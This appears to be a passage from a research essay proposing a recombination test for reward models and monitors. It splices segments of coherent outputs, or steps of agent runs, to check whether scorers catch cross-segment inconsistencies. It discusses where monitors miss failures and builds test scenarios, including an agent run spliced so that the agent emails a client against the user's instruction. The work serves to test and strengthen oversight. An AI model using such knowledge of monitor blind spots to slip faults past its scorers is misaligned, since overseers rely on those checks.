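Comparing every pair of segments in a 100-segment output takes 4,950 comparisons and still misses faults that only show up across three or more segments, such as a series of small purchases that exceeds a budget. For names, extracting every version from the document and comparing them with a program takes less computation. *GRAFT* uses a score of this kind, which measures how consistently a translation renders each term.

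For agents, carrying out actions can take more resources than judging them. With SWE-TRACE's larger model, running several complete attempts in parallel and choosing one resolved 69.9% of issues, took 63.8 minutes per issue and needed 392 executions in the software environment. Using the rubric to choose among possible actions before carrying them out resolved 71.2%, took 36.5 minutes and needed 128 executions.

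### A recombination test for reward models and monitors

Mixed documents like those of Kim and colleagues could be used to test any reward model or monitor, but no published study appears to have done this outside translation.

The test starts with two coherent outputs for the same task, A and B, which have matching segments. Swapping every second segment produces two mixed outputs, A₁B₂A₃B₄ and B₁A₂B₃A₄. Together, the mixed outputs contain the same segments as the coherent ones, so neither pair has better segments on average. Random mixing, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, matches segment quality only approximately.

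The scorer then compares each coherent output with each mixed one, making four comparisons. A scorer that only averages isolated segment scores will prefer the coherent output in exactly two of them, barring ties. A beats the first mixture only if A's even-numbered segments score higher than B's, and B beats the second only if A's score lower. The same applies to the odd-numbered segments in the other two comparisons. If the scorer prefers the coherent output clearly more than 50% of the time, it must therefore be using something besides isolated segment scores.

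Before running the test, researchers need to confirm that people can tell the coherent outputs from the mixed ones, and should check for superficial clues. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for such clues in a benchmark of paired responses by measuring how many words the two responses share and testing whether reward models keep their preferences after paraphrasing. In a recombination test, researchers should paraphrase one segment at a time and keep names fixed, because rewriting a whole document could repair its inconsistencies. They could also swap segments between two outputs that already use the same names and style. A scorer that penalises these harmless mixtures as heavily as the incoherent ones is probably reacting to the joins between segments.

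The main result would be how often the scorer prefers the coherent output. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, but it is larger if some comparisons come from the same task, because those are not independent. For a monitor that only raises alarms, paired discrimination is the better measure. Running the test with different prompts would also help show why a scorer misses failures. If a judge prefers coherent outputs only when the prompt asks about consistency, it is given enough of the output to detect the problem, but its usual prompt is too narrow.

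Mixing can test consistency but not omissions. A possible addition is the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which creates test data for a reward model by having a language model rewrite a response to include a chosen fault while still looking natural. For a cross-segment fault, researchers would also have to check that each rewritten segment remained acceptable on its own.

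Agent runs need a different design because later steps depend on earlier results. If one run names a file "report" and another names it "summary", a spliced run may try to open a file that doesn't exist. A judge could detect the splice from the error message alone.

Researchers could avoid this by swapping only steps that don't depend on each other. Suppose one run books a train and a hotel for 3 May and another books both for 4 May, when either date is acceptable. Swapping the hotel bookings produces two runs with mismatched dates, although each booking is acceptable by itself. They would then run each new sequence in a fresh environment so that the tool results are real. All four runs should end with the same reply, such as "Your trip is booked", so that the reply doesn't reveal which runs have mismatched dates.

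For steps that do depend on each other, researchers could save a run halfway and have an agent finish it twice. The agent would have the full history the first time, but the second time it would lack one fact, such as the user's earlier instruction not to contact a client. It could then respond sensibly to the files it finds and still email the client. The two continuations would no longer contain the same steps, so people who hadn't seen the earlier part of the run would have to confirm that the steps in both looked equally acceptable.
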